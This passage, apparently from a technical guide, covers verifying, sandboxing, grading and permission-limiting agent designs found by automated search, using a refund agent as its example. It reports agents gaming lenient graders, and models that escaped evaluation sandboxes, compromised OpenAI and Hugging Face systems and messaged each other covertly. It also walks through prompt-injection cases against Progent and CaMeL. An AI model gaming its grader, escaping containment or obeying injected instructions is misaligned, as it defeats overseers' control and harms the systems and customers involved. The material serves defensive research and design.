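A language model usually derives these conditions from the instructions for each step, so Lean may prove the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues manually checked the 12 workflows in their main experiments and found 36 errors in 1,460 conditions, or about 2.5%. Correcting them changed none of the verdicts. Of the 1,460 conditions, 158 needed a model's judgment to check in a recorded run.

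Models can do much worse at translating requirements into formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Short conditions for single steps are probably easier to translate than whole planning problems, but the shop should still write the conditions for approval and payment itself and let a model handle only the less important ones.

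### Whether verified workflows perform better

To test whether the semantic check is useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly picked three that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five models.

| Benchmark | Passed the check | Failed the check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
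| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

Each group's average covers only three workflows, and the passing ones may also have been better in ways unrelated to the check. A repair experiment provides better evidence. The check had shown that one software workflow ran its steps in isolation, so later steps had no access to information from earlier ones. Fixing this raised the workflow's success rate from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

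Asking a model for its opinion was a poor substitute for the formal check. GPT-5.5 scored the six software workflows on similar criteria. It gave its highest score, 8, to one workflow that had passed the check and one that had failed, and its lowest, 0, to one that had passed.

A related method, LeanEvolve, revises the workflow using the diagnosis of a failed run. It raised the average success rate on the software problems by 7.47 points, but it tried the revised workflow on the same problem and could use the results of that problem's tests. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

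All these results measure how well the agents did their tasks. A workflow that passes the checks can still make a payment without approval unless someone has written the approval rule as a condition.

### Recovering a graph from existing code

Many agents already exist as ordinary Python programs, and the shop may want to check one before using it as a starting point for a search. The connections are often hard to find in the code. In OpenAI's agent framework, for example, a developer can list a second agent under `handoffs`, and the first agent may then pass the conversation to it. No line of the program calls the second agent directly, so a general code checker can miss the connection.

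*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that recognizes 143 such constructs from five Python frameworks. It reads the source code without running it, traces each name back to its definition, and produces a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. The graph records which parts belong together, where control can pass, and where information can flow. For instance, if one agent writes to a shared memory and another reads from it, the graph includes a flow of information from the first to the second.

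The analysis looked for places where text in a prompt can influence the input of a powerful tool, such as one that sends emails or runs commands. It flagged 238 (4.4%) of 5,399 programs from GitHub, with 4,357 findings in total. The most common risk was sending data to an outside service. The median analysis time was 14 seconds per program.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the findings by hand and judged 73 to be correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the tool was less dangerous than its label, for example because it could only read files. They also looked at 100 agents with powerful tools and no findings, and discovered nine missed risks, so a clean result does not prove that an agent is safe. Most of the missed risks involved custom code around the tools, or tools that the program attaches while it runs.

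This search would probably flag even a well-designed refund agent, because what the customer writes is supposed to affect the refund. The published search also doesn't exclude tools that require approval. But the graph records approval rules, so the shop could delete the steps that require approval and check whether any route to `issue_refund` remains, as in the path check.

AgentFlow and Agentproof can both misread a program. Frameworks change quickly, so Wang and colleagues have to keep updating their list of constructs. Automated search makes this harder, because a designer allowed to write any Python can invent structures that no list includes. Requiring new designs to use a fixed set of constructs, and rejecting anything the tool doesn't recognise, would make the tool's graphs more reliable.

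### Designs that change while they run

All these checks cover only the design as it was when checked. Some frameworks let an agent add steps, tools or other agents during a run, and the earlier result doesn't apply to the changed design. Dantas and colleagues note that static checks like Agentproof's need a finite graph in advance, while most agents in use plan as they go. They suggest rechecking designs piece by piece as they change, or building plans from templates that have already passed.

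Another option is to let the agent write new code, but only in a language that a checker can handle. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon in which agents write their own tools as small Lean programs. Before it loads one, the system makes three checks:

1. The program must be a single expression, without local recursion and using only approved building blocks. The system checks the form first, because even processing Lean source code can run parts of it.
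2. The program must list the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. Lean's type checker rejects a program that uses anything else.
3. The agent must already have all the access on that list.

A refund agent built this way could write a calculator for an unusual discount. The checker would confirm that the calculator can't make payments, but the calculator could still get the amount wrong.

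Eisenach and colleagues have proved that an accepted program uses none of the forbidden kinds of expression and that every building block it names directly is an approved one. They acknowledge that they have not proved that these checks together fully contain a malicious program, though they support that claim with arguments and tests.

Rechecking the refund graph after every change would take a fraction of a second. It is harder to make sure that no change takes effect before the check finishes. Fingerprints can help with this too, if the software that runs the agent loads only versions that have passed.

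## Testing designs in a sandbox with a grader they cannot alter

A refund design can pass every static check and still pay the wrong amount, so the search has to run it. Because nobody knows how the design will behave before it runs, the shop has to limit the damage it can do during the test and keep it from influencing its own score.

### A practice shop for the refund agent

The refund agent can't practise on real customers, so the shop needs a small copy of its systems, with invented orders in a simulated database and a fake payment service that records payments without moving money. One model plays the customer. An ordinary program plays the person who approves large refunds. It should sometimes refuse and sometimes not answer, because otherwise a design that treats silence as approval would appear to work.

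The fake payment service should also fail in the ways the real one does. For example, it could record a payment but reply too late. If a candidate then retries and pays twice, the service's ledger will show both payments.

One test then goes as follows:

1. The search program starts a new container from a stored image and copies in the candidate, after confirming that its fingerprint matches the version that passed the static check.
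2. The container can reach only the practice shop's tools and a relay, which forwards calls to the fixed model. The relay runs outside the container and holds the key to the model account.
3. The candidate works through the cases one at a time, and the search program resets the database after each.
4. The search program stops the candidate when it finishes or reaches a limit on time, memory or spending.
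5. The search program collects the messages and the payment ledger, then deletes the container.
6. A grader in a second container compares these records with the correct outcomes.

Each measure stops a different failure.

| Measure | Failure it stops | Example in the refund search |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh container | One candidate affects the test of another | A candidate leaves a file of correct refunds for its successor |
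| Network off by default | The candidate contacts outside systems | A new messaging step emails a real customer |
| Read-only files | The candidate changes something the test relies on | A candidate edits the return rules to match its mistakes |
| No credentials | A mistake reaches a real account | A candidate finds the live payment key in a settings file |
| Time, memory and spending caps | One bad design uses up the budget | Two steps keep sending a claim back to each other |
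| Separate scoring | The candidate reads the answers or changes its score | A candidate opens the grader's list of correct refunds |
| Hidden cases | The candidate fits the practice cases only | A rule recognises the invented order numbers |
| Log outside the candidate's reach | The candidate's own record is wrong or incomplete | A tidied logging step omits failed payments |

### How the Infinity Machine separates search from scoring

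Most of these measures appear in a system that one person built and ran with a laptop and a cloud account. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that worked on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026, for about $180 in model usage. Each problem, such as finding a smaller circuit, had an answer that a program or data could check. The system can also propose changes to its own harness, but all fourteen results came from the original agent design, so they are better evidence about how sandboxes and graders hold up under a strong search than about the search for agent designs.

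The system is divided into a genome and a kernel. The genome contains everything the system may change about itself, such as prompts, tools and the designer's own procedure. The kernel contains the graders, the hidden data, the archive and the budget, and no agent can write to it. Ganesan's rule is that anything that would let an agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

For each proposal, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent works for up to about an hour in a fresh sandbox with the network off by default and the system files read-only. The agent gets the task, an earlier solution to build on and a summary of past public scores. The sandbox never contains graders, hidden data or credentials. When the agent finishes, the kernel scores the solution in another sandbox, once on public data and once on private data. No agent receives the private score. The kernel also records every tool call itself,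 so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it ran.

The private score is informative when the private data differ from the public data. In a chip-design task, the best design used 128.8 femtojoules per operation on the public workload and 130.1 on the private one. The original design used 578.9, so almost none of the gain depended on the public workload. For problems with an exact check, the private score comes from running the same check again, which can expose a falsified result but not a loophole in the check.

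Ganesan introduced a per-run spending cap after one 40-minute run cost $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88. The default cap is now $4, and the kernel checks it before every model call. An expensive call can still exceed the cap, so the shop should leave a margin.

Limits can also make good candidates fail. A 2-gigabyte memory limit stopped the evaluation of a valid solution, and an agent that reached its step limit would lose all its work before Ganesan changed the kernel to save the latest version. The refund search should record "stopped by a limit" separately from "wrong answer", or it may discard a good design because of a badly chosen limit.

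The separation between runs failed once, when two jobs that started in the same second shared a folder. Ganesan cancelled both and added a random suffix to the folder names.

### When the grader has a loophole

Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for any. The graders were weaker than the sandboxes, since agents exploited lenient graders four times, usually within a single iteration.

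One task was to build the smallest possible model that adds two ten-digit numbers, where size meant the number of parameters. After a legitimate design with five parameters, a later agent got the count down to one in two and a half minutes by moving four parameters into the program as constants, which the grader didn't count. Another task was to find planets in telescope data by the dips in a star's light. The grader gave credit for dips that occurred only once or twice, and an agent submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs.

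A sandbox doesn't help here, because the agents submitted answers that the grader scored too highly and never touched the grader itself. Ganesan reports that two of the verifiers (programs that check solutions) were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the score of the solution they started from, and in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from a grader flaw that Ganesan later corrected.

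The same thing could happen to the refund grader. If it compares only the total refund with the correct total, a design that pays 150 dollars as two unapproved payments of 75 dollars gets full marks. The grader also has to check the ledger and the approval records.

In two of the four incidents, the agent had openly described the loophole, once in its notebook and once when asked about risks for reviewers. Reading agents' notes is therefore an easy way to find some loopholes, but other checks are needed too.

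Ganesan also calibrated graders on cases with known answers. The final planet grader accepted 47 of 60 known objects from one list, 30 of 49 from another, and none of 80 random fake claims. The shop can do the same with correct refunds and refunds that contain deliberate errors, such as a missing approval or a payment to the wrong customer.

### A reversed score that no check caught

The Infinity Machine can also run without a person, with an agent writing the verifier. The kernel first runs the verifier on known cases. A second agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts, and the kernel replays each attempt. After the search, another agent checks the result with its own program, without seeing the verifier.

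In the first of three such runs, the second agent found that the task listed an outdated record of 215 for a certain kind of code, when a code of size 223 was already public. Without this check, the search could have reported an old result as a discovery. Across the three runs, the verifiers rejected every invalid solution the kernel replayed, between 18 and 24 per audit.

The second run still had a serious error. Its task was to find a smaller sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 comparisons. For a network with $n$ comparisons, the agent that wrote the task intended the first of these scores, but the kernel used the second:

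$$\text{intended} = \frac{186-n}{11} \qquad\qquad \text{installed} = \frac{n-175}{11}$$

| Comparisons | Intended score | Installed score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (an older network) | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the error did no harm. If one had, the search would have counted it as worse and left it out of the final report. The checks had tested whether the verifier accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better networks got higher scores. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in the chip task and noticed it before any agent ran.

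The shop can test for this with three harnesses whose quality it already knows: a good one, one that ignores the deadline for returns, and one that refunds every claim. If the grader doesn't rank the good one first, the shop shouldn't start the search.

### The precautions in Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* describes similar precautions for agents that can also rewrite the procedure that generates new agents. The researchers ran generated code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computation. Neither the agents nor the designer had access to the test tasks. The researchers logged and published all prompts, tool calls, code changes, failures and results, and had people oversee the experiments.

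In the main experiments, the agents also could not change how the system evaluated them or how it selected agents to build on. *Hyperagents* describes this as good for stability and safety, but also as a limit on how far the system can modify itself. In preliminary experiments, the system could change how it selected agents to build on.

*Hyperagents* acknowledges that withholding the test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the tasks used during the search. The tampering audit flagged most of the system's iterations, which is some reason to take that caveat seriously.

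The system also shows why an official log has to be separate. One agent wrote its own performance tracker, which saved scores to a file and calculated trends. Another feature stored notes on which versions had done well and what to try next. Both helped later agents improve, but those agents could also rewrite them. A refund search can let the designer keep such notes as long as nobody treats them as evidence of what happened.

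*Hyperagents* warns that sandboxes and controlled evaluations may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems grow more capable, and that the systems could change faster than people can audit them. The shop can run fewer rounds so that audits keep up, but this does little to stop a candidate that can escape its sandbox.

### What happens when agents write their own tests

Writing hidden cases takes work, so a team may be tempted to let the designer write the tests too. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far such tests can be trusted. Over ten rounds, a language model edited both a program that plays an Atari game and the tests for that program. The model received the score from its own tests, between 0 and 1. The researchers separately measured how well the program played hidden games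 under changed conditions, such as buttons that sometimes repeat the last action.

Seven models wrote programs for five games with no protection. In all 35 combinations, the program's final score on the model's own tests was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in every game, but its Pong program got the lowest possible result in the game itself. In some cases the model never found a good strategy. In others it found one but later edited it out, and its tests did not detect the loss.

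This can happen without intent to cheat. If the model misunderstands the game, the program and the tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. A refund designer that misreads the return deadline as 60 days instead of 30 would write tests that expect late refunds to be approved.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit for any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of this evidence when a candidate is at least as good as the current program, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. Suppose the gate rejects whenever the evidence falls in a set $R$. Its chance of rejecting a good candidate is $\alpha = P_+(R)$, and its chance of accepting a bad one is $\beta = 1 - P_-(R)$. Adding them gives

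$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big(P_-(R) - P_+(R)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If that difference is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 0.4. The result doesn't mean that self-written tests are always useless. It means that no cleverer rule can rescue them when good and bad candidates produce nearly the same evidence.

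### Five ways to accept a change

The researchers then compared five acceptance mechanisms:

- **No protection** leaves the agent's edits unchecked.
- **Monotone** lets the agent change its tests only to make them stricter.
- **Discriminative** requires a candidate to beat a trivial program.
- **Endogenous gate** lets the agent's own tests decide, and keeps the last accepted program and tests if a candidate fails.
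- **SEAL** (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop) compares the candidate with the current program in hidden games that the agent can neither choose nor inspect.

SEAL still lets the agent write tests and use them for debugging. If the current program scores $b$ in the hidden games and the candidate scores $c$, SEAL accepts the candidate when

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\, \rho\,|b|)$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a drop it tolerates. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the candidate. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. A separate set of hidden games measures the final result and never affects acceptance.

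The table shows average final scores in the game Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. The last column gives scores for a variant of SEAL that also shows the agent its hidden scores.

| Model | No protection | Monotone | Discriminative | Endogenous gate | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
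| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL had the highest average for every model, though a variant of SEAL tied it for one. Stricter self-written tests did worse than no protection for four of the six models, because an agent can make its tests stricter while still testing the wrong thing. Revealing the scores never helped. Each average comes from three runs, so some of these differences are uncertain. For example, the runs behind Doubao's average of 35.1 differed by as much as about 52 points.

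The number of proposals varied across those runs, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with four models, that kept it equal. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the endogenous gate and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain came with the endogenous gate, which used the agent's own tests and kept the last accepted version. SEAL's hidden games added only 1.5 points on average, and DeepSeek scored slightly higher with the endogenous gate than with SEAL. At least in Breakout, the evidence for keeping old versions is stronger than the evidence for sealing the tests.

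In three other games, SEAL was compared only with no protection. It did better in nine of twelve combinations, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. For example, GPT-5.5's score in Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640.

Hidden games are only a sample, so a higher score in them does not guarantee a better program. In one run, SEAL accepted a program that raised the score in the hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses but left the worse program in place.

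### Dividing the refund cases

A refund search needs three sets of cases for the same reason. If the shop invents 400 cases, it could use 200 for practice and let the designer read the transcripts. Another 100 would decide whether a candidate replaces the current design, and the designer would see only a yes or no. The last 100 would stay unused until the search ends. The hidden sets should include different wording, unusual orders and failing services, so that shortcuts that work on the practice cases don't work on them too.

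Yes-or-no answers also leak some information, but much less than scores do. Ten such answers can form at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different sequences. A longer search leaks more, so the shop should replace the hidden cases from time to time.

The small drops that SEAL tolerates can also add up, because it compares each candidate with the latest accepted design. Suppose the shop tolerates a 5% drop and starts with 80 correct cases out of 100. After ten accepted candidates that each lose the full 5%, the expected number of correct cases is $80 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 48$. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier design would prevent this decline.

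### When the isolation itself fails

All these measures depend on the sandbox, which can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

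The separation between agents failed too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the outside reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their findings can't show how often such incidents happened at other times.

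Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first changes went beyond the sandbox around the model. The company also began to isolate software that handles model outputs, since an output could compromise that software. It removed vulnerable shared services, cut back permanent access rights, and divided its network so that compromising one part would not give access to the rest.

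By October, OpenAI had moved the training and evaluation of its frontier models to offline environments and assigned its strongest models to look for ways out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of problem the models found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes training without live internet access and a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

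A refund search poses a much smaller risk because its task doesn't reward candidates for hacking. But the shop's relay and grader process text from an untrusted candidate, so they need their own isolation. The grader should treat a candidate's output as data and never run it. Candidates that run at the same time shouldn't share folders, stored results or a message service.

The shop can also test the sandbox before each search. A harmless program inside the container tries to reach an outside address, open the grader's files, change the log and exceed its time limit, and the search starts only if every attempt fails. This catches setup mistakes, but not ways around the restrictions that nobody has thought of. The researchers in Axios's report expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The practice shop should therefore run on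 a separate machine, with no real customer data and no connection to the systems that pay real refunds.

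## Limiting the tools, data and network access a design can have

Once a refund agent leaves the practice shop, it works with real orders and a payment service that moves real money. The damage a bad design can do then depends on what it can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, the standard guide, a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this principle in 1975. A refund agent needs the order the customer is asking about, but not the whole order database, a command line or open internet access.

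Many agents start with far more tools than their task needs. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running personal agents. OpenClaw offered at least 15 tools in every session, but an agent that summarised a document used only one.

The access an agent needs also depends on its design. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares two plans for the same report. One processes approved records locally, and the other sends a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it has, although the task doesn't require them all. A search over designs for a shop's refund agent could produce a similar pair, with one design translating customers' messages inside the shop and another sending them to a translation website. If both score equally well, the shop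 should keep the one that needs less access.

### Why permissions belong outside the harness

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists permission boundaries among the parts of a harness, alongside tools and memory. That describes many ordinary agents well, but in a full-code search, including permissions in the harness would let the designer edit its own limits. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an agent that can rewrite its policy files has already escaped control. Shah and Kathrotia agree, and add that an edited harness must never give itself broader access than its parent had.

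These limits matter even if the designer isn't malicious. When a candidate fails with the error "permission denied", the obvious repair is to add the missing permission.

The shop can prevent this with a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the permission list and the keys to the order database and the payment service. The harness sends each request to the gateway, which makes the call only if the list permits it. The harness has no keys and no other network connection, so its code cannot contact the payment service directly.

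The gateway must be the only route to tools, data and the network. Sidik and Rokach's system checked the tool calls in a model's replies, but one agent framework could run commands through a local component that bypassed the check. These commands returned real files from the host computer. Keys can also leak, because programs often keep them in environment variables, and any program they start inherits those variables unless someone removes them.

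The gateway also has to enforce the rule the shop actually approved. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still lets the agent write to anyone. In the refund shop, "refund this order, up to the price paid" could similarly become a credential that permits any payment.

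### Separate permissions for the designer, the candidate and the deployed agent

A refund search involves three programs with different jobs, so each needs its own permissions.

| Program | What it needs | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Practice transcripts and scores, and a folder for new designs | Payment tools, real customer data, hidden cases, the permission list |
| Candidate under test | Practice versions of the tools its design declares | Real keys, outside network access, the grader's files |
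| Deployed agent | The current customer's orders, the return rules and the payment tool | Other customers' orders, the design files, the permission list |

The designer can do harm even though it never pays anyone, because its edits affect every later customer. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks, and the rules stayed active on clean tasks. A designer that reads real customer messages would be open to the same attack, which is another reason to use invented messages.

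A candidate that passes the tests shouldn't automatically get the deployed agent's permissions. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) says that "creating capabilities must not confer authority" and recommends permissions that expire. For example, the refund agent's access to an order could end when the case closes.

### A fixed ceiling and no widening without review

A workable rule has three parts. Each design declares the access it needs, a program compares the declaration with a fixed ceiling, and no edit may widen access without review. Let $A(G)$ be the access that candidate $G$ declares, $A(B)$ the access of the last design a person approved, and $K$ the ceiling. The program then does one of three things:

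- If $A(G) \not\subseteq K$, it rejects the candidate.
- If $A(G) \subseteq K$ but $A(G) \not\subseteq A(B)$, it sets the candidate aside for review.
- If $A(G) \subseteq K$ and $A(G) \subseteq A(B)$, the candidate continues.

A candidate design that includes a command line fails at once, because the shop's ceiling doesn't allow one. Read access to a customer's past refunds may be within the ceiling, but a person has to approve it first.

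The declaration is useful only if the gateway enforces it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes how to combine declaration and enforcement for agents' skills. A skill's developer declares what the skill can access, a static check compares the declaration with the code before installation, and a sandbox blocks any undeclared access while the skill runs.

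Reviewing each edit separately can still let access grow too far. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives an example in three steps: an agent first loosens a test so that unfinished work passes, later lets a new tool write data, and in the end switches off the approval that this tool needed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls accepted changes that add up to wider authority "boundary drift". The fixed ceiling limits this drift.

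The ceiling may change, for example if the shop decides that the agent no longer needs customers' addresses. Many searches return to old designs and build on them, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend retesting archived designs whenever the rules tighten. Otherwise the search could build on a design that no longer passes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes enforcing review automatically by tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change to these invalidates the credentials until someone authorises the agent again. This suits a design search well, except that an agent's memory may change in every conversation. The shop could instead fingerprint only the design and treat the memory as untrusted data.

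### A merged step with no new permissions

Suppose the approved refund design has these three model steps, and an ordinary program passes the relevant order to `decide`.

| Step | Reads | Can call | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_claim` | Customer messages | Nothing | An order number and one of five reasons |
| `decide` | The claim, the order and the return rules | `issue_refund` | A decision |
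| `reply` | Customer messages and the decision | `send_message` | Nothing |

The payment tool itself asks a person to approve anything above 100 dollars.

The designer finds that some valid claims fit none of the five reasons. It merges `read_claim` and `decide` into one model call that reads the customer's messages, the order and the rules, and can issue the refund. This candidate may well handle more claims correctly. It also passes the access check, because the design as a whole already had permission to read messages and call `issue_refund`, so $A(G) = A(B)$.

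But only the merged design lets the model that issues refunds read the customer's full message. A customer might write that a manager has already agreed to refund 95 dollars for a late return. In the approved design, `read_claim` reduces this message to an order number and a reason, so the model that pays never sees the claim about the manager. In the merged design, that model reads the claim before deciding whether to pay. If it acts on the claim, the payment goes through without a person seeing it, since it is below 100 dollars.

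Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. It arises when a program holds authority from one party, takes requests from another, and can't keep the two apart. Here, the merged step holds the shop's authority to pay and takes requests from the customer.

The shop therefore has to declare access for each step and each flow of data. One way is to replace $A(G)$ with a set of pairs

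$$F(G) = \{(d, a) : \text{free text from source } d \text{ can reach a model that may take action } a\}$$

and apply the same three-part rule to it. The pair (customer messages, `send_message`) is in the approved design, because `reply` needs it. The pair (customer messages, `issue_refund`) is not, so the merged candidate needs a review, or fails if the ceiling excludes that pair. The designer could instead add a sixth reason, "other", and send those claims to a person.

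The check also has to cover shared memory and outside connections. If `reply` saves notes that `decide` reads, customer text would reach the payment step without any merge. A permitted translation website can receive a customer's address along with the text to be translated.

### Checking each tool call with Progent

A declaration made before deployment can't contain details that the agent learns only during a case, such as the price of the order. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a policy and can adjust the policy as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Progent blocks calls that match no rule, and by default the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

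A refund case might start with a policy that allows `issue_refund` for order 4417, up to 100 dollars. After the agent reads the order and finds a price of 80 dollars, a language model proposes lowering the limit to 80. Progent then compares the calls allowed by the new policy $P'$ and the old policy $P$. If

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

the update only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update needs approval. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Here it searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If a misleading message persuades the model to add order 5120, the solver finds such a call, and the update has to wait.

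On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that experiment, all requests for wider permissions were approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so the reviews shouldn't take much time.

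Progent's first policy comes from the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest. In the refund shop, the user is a customer who may be lying, so the policy should come from the shop's own instructions.

Progent also has fixed "generic" policies that take priority over the changing ones. These can enforce the ceiling only if the shop writes them as explicit prohibitions, such as "forbid `issue_refund` above the price paid". A generic list of permitted tools doesn't work as a ceiling, because in the published algorithm a call that no generic rule covers goes on to the changing policy, which may allow it. The shop therefore has to fix the list of available tools separately.

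Each check covers only the current call. If the agent pays 80 dollars twice for order 4417, both calls satisfy the rule. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem, in which an agent allowed to buy one item delegates to two others that are each allowed to buy one. They solve it with a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. The refund gateway could reserve the amount for an order before paying, and keep it reserved if the payment service times out.

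Progent also doesn't track where the arguments came from. An invented story could lead the merged step to pay the correct price for the correct order without breaking any rule.

### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, deals with this problem more directly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and writes a short Python program that calls the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can apply a security policy before each tool call.

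For the refund agent, the trusted instructions would come from the shop, and the customer's messages would count as data. The program might look like this, where `extract` uses the quarantined model:

```
order_id = extract(messages, "order number")
reason = extract(messages, "one of five reasons")
order = read_order(order_id)
if within_rules(order, reason):
    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
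```

A message that asks for 95 dollars doesn't change the amount, because the program takes the amount from the order. The message also can't add a step. The merged design would be impossible, because the model that plans the payments never reads customer text.

The customer can still influence which branch the program takes, for example by falsely claiming that the goods arrived broken. The customer also supplies the order number, so the shop needs a policy requiring the order to belong to that customer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans are hard to analyse in advance because of features they inherit from Python, so a lot depends on the interpreter's checks during the run.

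CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a coworker. One database entry contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the entry as data but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent took the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email to the outside address.

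Adding a helper agent is an ordinary edit in a design search, so a candidate could lose CaMeL's protection even though every agent in it still uses CaMeL. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

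### How many tasks the limits cost

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the number of completed tasks marginally or not at all when no attack was present. CaMeL caused a larger loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 industrial tasks that require several agents, and CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two models. These runs had no additional security policies, so the losses come from the separation itself. The privileged model has to plan how to use each tool's output before anyone has seen it, which is hard when, for example, an order turns out to have two parcels and only one has arrived.

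Two papers that introduce competing systems compared Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Kairos* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and averaged results over four groups of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code of Progent and CaMeL and counted results over all 97 tasks.

| Comparison | Measure | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | Tasks completed without an attack | 82.1% | 40.4% |
| *Kairos* | Successful attacks | 5.4% | 0.4% |
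| *SecureClaw* | Tasks completed without an attack | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | Successful attacks | 3.8% | 0.0% |

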